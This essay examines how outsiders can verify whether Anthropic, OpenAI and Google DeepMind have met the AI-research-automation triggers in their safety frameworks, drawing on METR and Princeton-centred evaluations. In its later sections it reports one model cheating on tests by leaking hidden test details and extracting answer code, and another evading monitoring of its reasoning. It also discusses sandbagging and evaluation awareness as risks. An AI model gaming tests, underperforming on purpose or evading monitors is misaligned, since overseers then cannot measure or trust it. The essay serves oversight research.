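# Checking from outside whether AI has sped up AI research: capability triggers and usage triggers

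## Research-automation triggers and what it means to check one from outside

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and development that produces AI systems, from writing code to choosing research directions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that train the most capable models, all treat it as a possible source of severe harm. Each has published a description of the point at which it thinks stronger precautions become necessary. Whether a company has reached that point is largely a question of fact, but most of the facts are known only inside the company, so people outside often have little more than its word.

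These descriptions are part of what the industry calls a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities or events call for which safeguards. A trigger is a condition in the framework that calls for stronger safeguards or reporting once a model or a company meets it. Anthropic and OpenAI call triggers "thresholds", and Google DeepMind calls them "Critical Capability Levels". A fairly simple trigger in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. If a model meets it, Anthropic commits to running filters against dangerous requests, controlling who gets exemptions from them, and paying outsiders to look for ways around them. Someone outside Anthropic who doubts its verdict on that trigger can, at least in principle, test the model.

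The frameworks began as voluntary documents and have since acquired some legal weight. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Meanwhile, Anthropic, at least, has loosened its commitments about what it will do when a trigger is crossed. GovAI recounts that under the first version of its policy, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It still promises to delay work in some circumstances, for instance when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model that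 crosses the research trigger. In most other cases, crossing the trigger requires Anthropic to do more and disclose more, but it can keep building in the meantime.

Faster AI research is a concern mainly because it could leave less time to deal with risks. Anthropic reasons that automated AI research could speed up capability gains so much that every other danger on its list, weapons included, develops very quickly. OpenAI has made a similar argument about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company warned that AI could advance faster than people can understand or supervise, and that people could lose practical control over how it develops. Anthropic also notes that by the time a developer meets the trigger,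 AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind the developer's risk assessments, and may be capable of manipulating it. On either argument, faster research need not be harmful in itself, since safety research could speed up too, but it becomes dangerous when capabilities advance faster than the work of checking them.

### Capability triggers and usage triggers

Anthropic heads the first column of its table of triggers "Capability or usage threshold", a distinction that is useful for all three developers. A developer meets a capability trigger when a model could automate or speed up AI research, whether or not anyone uses it that way. It meets a usage trigger when researchers' use of AI has sped up AI research. Capability triggers concern potential speedup, which is how much faster AI research could go if a developer made full use of the model. Usage triggers concern realized speedup,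 which is how much faster the research is going than it would have gone without AI.

Potential speedup can be higher or lower than realized speedup. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. During those two weeks a new model could meet a capability trigger while adding nothing to realized speedup.

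The reverse seems to have happened at Anthropic already. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses their risks, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining the company's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, but that human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants. If METR is right, a company can roughly double its pace with models that still depend on its staff. A framework whose only trigger is the capability to fully replace researchers would miss that speed-up.

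### Anthropic's two routes

Anthropic's research trigger can be met through either capability or usage. In version 3.4 of its policy, effective 8 July 2026, the trigger covers AI that could do the work of large, elite research teams, or dramatically speed it up, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it considers that field easier to assess.

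Under the capability route, Anthropic will consider the trigger met if it determines that its models could fully substitute for its entire set of research scientists and research engineers at competitive costs, which it defines as within a factor of 5. So a model that could do all of the work at four times the cost of the human staff would count, but one that could do it at ten times the cost would not. A model that could do nine-tenths of the work for almost nothing would also not count under this route.

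The usage trigger concerns what Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress. To meet it, the company must observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at twice each of two comparison rates. The first is the counterfactual baseline, which is the estimated rate of progress if AI had not contributed significantly to the research. The second is the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has observed without such contributions, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress in capabilities, which is what the trigger requires.

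The word "plausible" sets a low burden of proof for causation, which is probably wise because causation is hard to establish here. The word "expect" means Anthropic can meet the trigger on a forecast, before any model shows the effect. The whole passage depends on what "we determine", so the developer still judges its own case, even where it invites outsiders to comment.

The wording of the usage trigger has also changed. In February 2026 Anthropic described it as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explained on its page of policy updates that readers had found this ambiguous between faster progress and more productive researchers, and that it meant faster progress. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 2 April, therefore compared progress with the counterfactual baseline alone. Under that wording, the trigger could be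 met even if overall AI progress were constant or slowing, as long as it would be far slower without AI tools. The July wording excludes this case because Anthropic thinks such a trend might simply continue, with the gains from AI and the drag from everything else offsetting each other, whereas the trigger is supposed to capture the onset of runaway acceleration. Anthropic concedes in the changelog that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

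In July, Anthropic added a comparison with past progress, which made one part of the trigger easier for outsiders to check but the trigger as a whole harder to meet. Past progress leaves a record of test scores and dates, whereas nobody can observe the counterfactual baseline, because it describes a world in which the researchers did not have the tools they had. Anyone who claims that the company has crossed the threshold needs to say which version they mean. Another version may follow, since UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic was considering a further update to the policy.

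The first positive verdict by the usage route came in November 2026. Anthropic had written in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the trigger, and on 10 November it filed an amendment stating that it had (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this conclusion on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety document that accompanies the release), Anthropic had said that it did not think that model had met the trigger, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card covers a single model and the amendment covers where the company's research is heading.

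### OpenAI's levels and Google DeepMind's

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two levels, High and Critical, for each type of risk. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

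One of the risk types is AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is capable of fully automated AI R&D, and OpenAI accepts either of two signs. The leading indicator, which should appear before the effects do, is an AI agent that does a research scientist's job better than people do. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in around four weeks, a fifth of the calendar time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace that OpenAI can sustain for several months.

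The leading indicator is a capability trigger and the lagging indicator is a usage trigger, though OpenAI calls both capability thresholds. The High threshold is harder to classify. A mid-career engineer's skill is a capability, but the threshold is defined by the model's impact on OpenAI's own researchers, which depends on how they work and what else slows them down. The most natural reading is probably that a model meets the threshold if it could have this impact were every researcher given access to it. That would make High a capability trigger, but one measured by the kind of effect a usage trigger measures.

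OpenAI's lagging indicator, a fivefold pace sustained for months, is also far more demanding than Anthropic's usage route, which requires only that the company expect a doubling. The baselines differ, so the two can't be compared exactly, but a developer progressing at about twice its former rate could reach Anthropic's threshold while still far below OpenAI's. Two companies in the same position could therefore correctly make opposite announcements.

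These levels may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still applying the existing levels on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met that Critical level. By 18 November, OpenAI had described additional requirements in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves from one stage of development to the next.

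Google DeepMind separates the two kinds of trigger most clearly. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI, at approximately comparable all-inclusive costs. It reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to accelerate AI development and AI progress has substantially accelerated from historical rates as a result. Automation is a capability trigger with a cost condition, similar to Anthropic's replacement route but stricter on cost. Acceleration is a usage trigger, and Google DeepMind puts no figure on "substantially", so outsiders have no number to check. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, reports that Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached.

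### Three grades of outside check

External verifiability is the degree to which an outsider can establish whether a developer has met a trigger without taking the developer's word for it. Its grade depends on where the outsider's evidence comes from.

*Produced evidence* is evidence that the outsider creates. An outside evaluator is a person or body, independent of the developer, that tests the developer's models or reviews its evidence. To produce evidence, the evaluator gets access to a model, chooses the tasks and scores the results. METR has done this for several Claude models by estimating their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Such a test requires no company records, and a second evaluator can repeat it. But the evaluator still depends on the developer for access,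 and the models that matter most for research may be ones that the public has never used. The acceleration that METR described at Anthropic came from unreleased models, according to The Indian Express, and the latest of them finished training only in September or October 2026.

With *inspected evidence*, the developer produces the evidence and the outsider examines it. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic are the leading example. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, lists what METR saw: internal test scores, data on how Anthropic trains its models, and interviews with the people who build them. METR's access had limits, though METR said that Anthropic shared more than it had expected. An inspector can ask for a missing record, notice that two records disagree, and question the person who compiled them, but cannot easily find out about records that nobody mentions.

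The public also learns less from an inspection than the inspector does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and say where they relied on redacted material. Readers cannot retrace METR's reasoning, but they can rely on its judgement instead of having to trust Anthropic's, which is a real improvement.

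The weakest grade is *claim only*, where the outsider reads what the developer has decided to publish. For most readers, most statements about research automation in system cards and model cards are of this grade, as was Anthropic's announcement of 10 November for anyone who had only the filing. A statement in a securities filing probably deserves more credence than the same statement in a blog post, because a company that misleads investors in a filing faces legal liability, but an outsider is no better able to check it.

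Higher-graded evidence is more independent, but it may still not answer the question. Full access doesn't guarantee the right answer either. UA.News reports that Anthropic, which has all of its own records, acknowledged in its prospectus that it had not always immediately identified significant acceleration in the past and might fail to recognise it in time in future. METR found that much of the evidence it inspected had more than one plausible interpretation, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too.

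Inspecting internal evidence can still change a verdict. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had crossed the threshold. METR then saw a private version of the risk report (Anthropic's periodic account of its models' risks, with its evidence and conclusions) and other internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The public documents alone would have provided a much weaker basis for that judgment.

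### What a trigger is about, and what decides it

A trigger's subject is the fact that would make it met, which is what a model could do for a capability trigger and how much research has sped up for a usage trigger. Its evidence is whatever someone uses to decide whether that fact holds. Roughly, outside tests provide the evidence for capability triggers, and internal records provide it for usage triggers. But a developer can decide whether a capability trigger is met using only internal evidence, and then an outsider is no better able to check it than a usage trigger.

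Anthropic came close to this in February 2026. Its policy at the time included a capability trigger for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but admitted that confidently ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". An outsider could run tests on Opus 4.6 but could not rerun those subjective assessments. When METR reviewed Anthropic's case on research automation that spring, it drew on public material such as the system card and on its own impressions of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that it also used a non-public document, which included some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

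OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence raises the same difficulty. The company favours basing the limits partly on perplexity, an almost pure capability measure that tracks how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the values OpenAI has published come from its own internal code, and third parties cannot verify them. The grade of check is therefore claim only. An outside body could raise the grade, while still measuring capability, by running a shared test on the same text.

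Conversely, outsiders can produce their own evidence about a usage trigger by plotting the scores of a developer's released models against their release dates and looking for a bend in the line. This evidence can mislead. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still make a case that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but that the internal models rule out this reading. Even a clear bend would not show that AI caused it.

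Evidence about one type of trigger can also bear on the other. If a company's records show a model doing a piece of research from start to finish, the model is capable of it. But a model that nobody has used for research may still be able to do it. A model's failure on research tasks is some reason to doubt that it caused a large speedup, provided that the evaluator tried hard enough to get its best performance through tools, prompts, computing budget or training (known as elicitation).

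Anthropic's word "expect" complicates the usage route, because the fact to be checked may not have happened yet. Tests of a current model can't settle what the next one will do for research. But an inspector can examine the trend, assumptions and internal results behind the forecast and say whether it is reasonable.

The table sorts each trigger by its subject and by the best grade of check an outsider can now get. Several triggers have split entries because a test can measure a model's skills without measuring the costs or staff that the trigger also mentions. The other two developers' usage triggers are graded one level lower on the public record because METR's inspection covered only Anthropic.

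| Trigger | Kind | Best outside check now available |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement route: models could substitute for all research scientists and engineers, within a factor of 5 on cost | Capability | Produced evidence for released models, on sample tasks; inspected evidence for unreleased models |
| Anthropic, acceleration route: progress observed or expected at double the rate, plausibly because of automation | Usage | Inspected evidence, with most of the key material redacted for the public |
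| OpenAI, High: impact like a mid-career research engineer assisting every researcher | Capability, measured by impact on staff | Produced evidence on the model's engineering skill; claim only on its impact inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator: a superhuman research-scientist agent | Capability | Produced evidence, if OpenAI gives access to the model |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator: a generational improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for months | Usage | Claim only, with public release dates as a rough guide |
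| Google DeepMind, automation level: can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at comparable cost | Capability | Produced evidence on sample tasks; claim only on cost and on the work of Google's teams |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level: use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress | Usage | Claim only |

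## Testing from outside what a model could do

To test whether a model meets a capability trigger, an outsider has to identify the model and the trigger's exact wording, get access, choose research tasks, measure how well skilled people do them, get the model's best performance, score it, and state what the result rules out. The developer's control over these steps ranges from almost complete to almost none. Two evaluations from the summer of 2026 show how much this procedure can establish. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the company's help, and a team centred on Princeton University tested commercially available models on research questions whose answers were still unpublished.

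### The model, the wording and the access

A verdict applies only to one version of a model and one version of a trigger. The trigger's wording is public, so an outsider can check on their own which version they are using. The version matters because developers revise their triggers. A model could meet the trigger for entry-level research that Anthropic had early in 2026 and still fall far short of the present one.

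Outside testers usually need the developer's help to pick the right model, because companies use new models internally before they announce them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before it was announced. An outsider who tested Anthropic's best released model during those weeks would have missed Mythos Preview.

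Anyone can buy access to a released model, but an evaluator also needs several things that only the developer can provide, or that the developer can provide far more cheaply than anyone else.

| Kind of access | What the evaluator can do with it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Test the model that the developer's staff use | The verdict concerns an older, weaker model |
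| A version without refusals | Tell inability from unwillingness | A model that declines a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it |
| Reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) | Look for cheating, and for signs that the model recognises the test | The evaluator sees only the model's actions and final answer |
| The developer's own tools and settings | Run the model in the software that suits it best | Poor software passes for poor ability |
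| Computing budget | Allow long runs, repeated attempts and real experiments | The model stops where the money does |

Restrictions on released models already hinder outside testing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in the Princeton-centred study *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities on frontier AI research. That limit may be a useful safeguard, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out how good the underlying model is at the research the trigger covers.

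Budgets differ too. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent $3,000 of model use for a six-day run, plus credits for the processors that run experiments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of model time per day in October at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. A larger budget would probably not have helped the study's two main runs, since both agents left more than half of the money unspent. But an outsider can't assume this in advance, and the developer can afford to test whether a larger budget changes the result.

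### Research tasks and human times

An evaluator can choose tasks without the developer's involvement. Most existing tests consist of engineering problems that a program can score. RE-Bench, for example, has people and AI agents work on seven machine-learning research problems under time limits, and PostTrainBench has agents improve small language models within a fixed time. Such tests are objective, cheap to repeat and easy to compare across models, but they leave out research for which nobody can define success in advance.

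Developers have material for more realistic tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' recorded sessions with Claude when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. Anthropic notes that the comparison isn't fair, because it picked moments when the human had chosen badly, but the trend bears on research judgement, which few public tests do. An outsider would need the session records to run this test.

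Next, the evaluator has to measure people, because a raw score does not show how a model compares with a researcher. The time horizon builds this comparison into the unit of measurement. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced it at METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, first timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, then ran models on the same tasks. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results. If a task takes a person t hours and the model's 50% horizon is h hours, the fitted chance that the model succeeds can be written as

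1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β, also estimated from the results, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, t must be h × 4^(−1/β), so if β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one.

This measurement depends heavily on who the people are. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results rest on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and that a specialist in the relevant field might be as much as ten times faster. A ten-hour task on METR's scale could then take an hour for someone at OpenAI who does that kind of work every day. Outsiders can recruit better samples if they have the money, but only the developer can supply its own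 researchers for comparison.

### Elicitation, scoring and the final statement

The same model can perform very differently depending on how the evaluator runs it. Agents work inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, stores its notes and prompts it to continue. In an early pilot, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex could not use their scaffold effectively, so they switched to Claude Opus 4.8. They first ran Opus 4.8 without reasoning, and the resulting papers were too poor to send to expert graders. With reasoning set to "extra-high", the literature reviews and the writing improved a lot. Had they stopped at either earlier point, they would have reported a much weaker result, and most of the weakness would have come from their own choices in running the test.

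Outsiders can vary prompts, scaffolds and reasoning effort on their own. They depend on the developer for its recommended settings, any internal tools that make the model more useful to staff than to paying customers, and usually extra training of the model on the kind of task being tested.

Scoring is easy when a program can do it. Open-ended work needs expert judges, and the obvious source, blind peer review at conferences, is inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of accept-or-reject decisions. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and publicise only the acceptances.

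The outsider then has to state whether this version of the model, with these tools and this budget, could do these tasks, and whether the trigger condition in the framework is therefore likely to hold. The outsider can write this conclusion without the developer's help, but may need the developer's permission to publish it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR generous access for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol: the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual refusals), the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex software, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR 2026). METR ran the model on its time-horizon tasks and got three very different results.

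| Treatment of attempts in which the model cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol included code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold.

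The three estimates differ so much because the longest tasks strongly influence the fitted curve and there are few of them. If the model passes nearly all of these, the data barely show where its success rate starts to fall. If METR discards the attempts with cheating, it has no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval stretches to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might also have managed the task without it, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do.

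METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It instead based its verdict on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR therefore did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

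This is a reasonable argument, but it is weaker than a direct test would have been. It starts from the assumption that the best existing models fell well short of automating research, and adds that the new one was not much better. METR had reasoned similarly about an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks through research automation, and it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, to be such an increment. But small increments add up, and if this argument is repeated, at some point a model only slightly better than the last one will cross the threshold without the comparison revealing it. The benchmark scores also came from OpenAI, so part of the verdict on a capability trigger rested on figures that METR had not produced.

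METR discloses that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and says it did not change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to mistake the arrangement for "robust formal oversight".

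### Research questions that nobody had answered in print

Kirgis and colleagues needed much less from developers. In their method, which they call a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the central question of a good research paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade its work as though they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent cannot have memorised the answer or found it online, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

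The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about how language models' personas are structured and how controllable they are. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables has drifted away from what the model was built for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in an open scaffold called OpenClaw, with full use of a virtual machine and the web. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

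On the conference's scale of 1 to 6, the authors gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' opening hypotheses were sensible and close to their own first ideas. The agents also did all of the engineering without help, including debugging rented processors, running hundreds of experiments and compiling finished manuscripts. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, so the forecasts about engineering were too pessimistic.

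The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results disappointed, and fell back on duller ones. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents also had AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a new approach.

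The study has some weaknesses. It covers two questions and five runs, two of them pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely any time soon, which they disclose. A bug also forced the team to reset the agent's session 14 times in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. However, the run with 14 resets did not differ from the other in quality, and the papers were bad enough that slightly more lenient grading would not have changed the outcome.

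The team also repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The agent found a better dataset, but it again ran underpowered experiments and made no novel contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. These repeated problems make it less likely that OpenClaw caused the original failures, although the team spent less time refining the Codex setup.

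Six of the paper's authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, and two of them helped write the original personas paper. The institute does not appear to have published a separate evaluation of research ability for the newest models.

### Tests that run out and models that notice them

By January 2026, METR's suite had grown to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). That was more than double the previous number of long tasks, but still too few. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't to bracket the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, and METR's interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the time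 horizon was at least 16 hours. Other tests have also become too easy for the best models. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data, scores rose from about 20% to nearly full marks in fifteen months.

Harder tasks are the natural remedy, but timing people on them takes a lot of work. If two specialists each attempted fifty 32-hour tasks, they would put in 3,200 hours. In November METR published a new round of results for public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes much longer tasks, with estimates of how long people would take. Using estimated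 times lets the suite measure longer horizons but makes the scale less certain. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The figure is third-hand, so it is best treated as a rough indication. A red line tied to a horizon of, say, two months would need a suite that can measure a horizon that long.

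Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. They could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This can be harder to detect than cheating to raise a score, which often leaves evidence, because a deliberate failure can look just like a genuine one. When METR (2025) evaluated GPT-5, it addressed this by reading the model's reasoning and having OpenAI answer a checklist about how it had trained the model. Both safeguards need the developer's cooperation, and the first may be becoming less reliable. OpenAI, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

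METR anticipated this difficulty in its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model misbehaved fairly openly, which somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If METR saw less misbehavior in a later model, it would not know whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that no conventional pre-release test can settle this, and that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

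### Solving set problems and choosing which to solve

Models do best where someone else has defined success. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Mythos Preview sped the code up about 52 times on average, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. In another Anthropic experiment, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

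The November update supports the same conclusion. Newsroom America reports that METR, which designs AI evaluations itself, had models design new ones, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cautions that the acceleration it has measured is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so developers can train models on them directly.

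Even on ordinary research work inside companies, agents do worse than their benchmark horizons suggest. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively. Part of the difference comes from the gap between general programmers and specialists, but Naam argues that the difference is too large for that to explain all of it. Real tasks are also messier than test tasks. Witkin lists several ways in which METR's test tasks are unrealistic, all of which METR had acknowledged. For example, they never involve other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource.

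How much this matters is disputed. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that models already excel at this incremental work. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, a model with poor research taste could still greatly speed up the field.

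The dispute is narrower for an outsider checking a particular trigger, though, because different results bear on different triggers. OpenAI's High threshold concerns engineering help, and the agents' engineering in the shadow evaluations is evidence that models are approaching it. The failures of judgement in the same runs are evidence against full automation and against Anthropic's replacement route being met, because a company's research staff includes the people who decide what to work on.

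### Why a success is firmer evidence than a failure

If one of the agents had returned a paper that the original authors wanted to accept, and the evaluator had ruled out leaked answers and human help, the result would have shown that the model could do that piece of research. A rejection could mean that the model lacks the ability, but it could also result from a bad scaffold, too little reasoning, a small budget, a refusal or a model that was not trying. A strong result therefore gives a lower limit on what the model can do, while a weak one gives an upper limit only for that model in that setup.

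Evaluators can make a weak result more convincing by changing the scaffold, raising the budget, and checking whether performance is still improving when they stop. They can also look at how the model failed. The shadow evaluations are more persuasive than their size suggests because evaluators could see in the logs that agents made poor choices with time and money to spare, which suggests that a lack of resources was not the only problem.

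A trigger as sweeping as Anthropic's complicates outside testing. A model's success on one project is firm evidence that it can do that project, but little evidence that it can do the work of a whole research department. Showing that the model is genuinely unable to do one essential part of the job would be enough to show that it cannot replace the department, which would settle the matter in the developer's favour. But outside tests are worst at establishing this kind of inability.

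### Replacing a whole research staff at a competitive cost

Even with perfect access to the model, an evaluator couldn't fully check Anthropic's replacement route. The evaluator would also need to know what Anthropic's research scientists and engineers do, how many of them do each kind of work, and which minor-looking tasks the rest of the work depends on. If a model did eight out of ten sample jobs well, whether it could replace the staff would depend on who does the other two, which the evaluator can't learn by testing the model. Google DeepMind's automation level has the same problem.

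An outside evaluator would also struggle to compare the costs of human and AI work. The evaluator needs to know the human researchers' salaries and overheads. A model's list price is public, but the developer's own cost of running it is not, and the cost of the AI work should also include failed attempts, computing for experiments and the time of anyone who supervises. Anthropic's factor of 5 allows for some error, but an outsider guessing at both costs could easily be wrong by more than that.

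METR has shown what an outside cost comparison might look like. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It used interviews with two leading contributors and a model's estimates to calculate that each one-percent speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. Six models then worked from an already highly optimised version of the code, each with up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best of them, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

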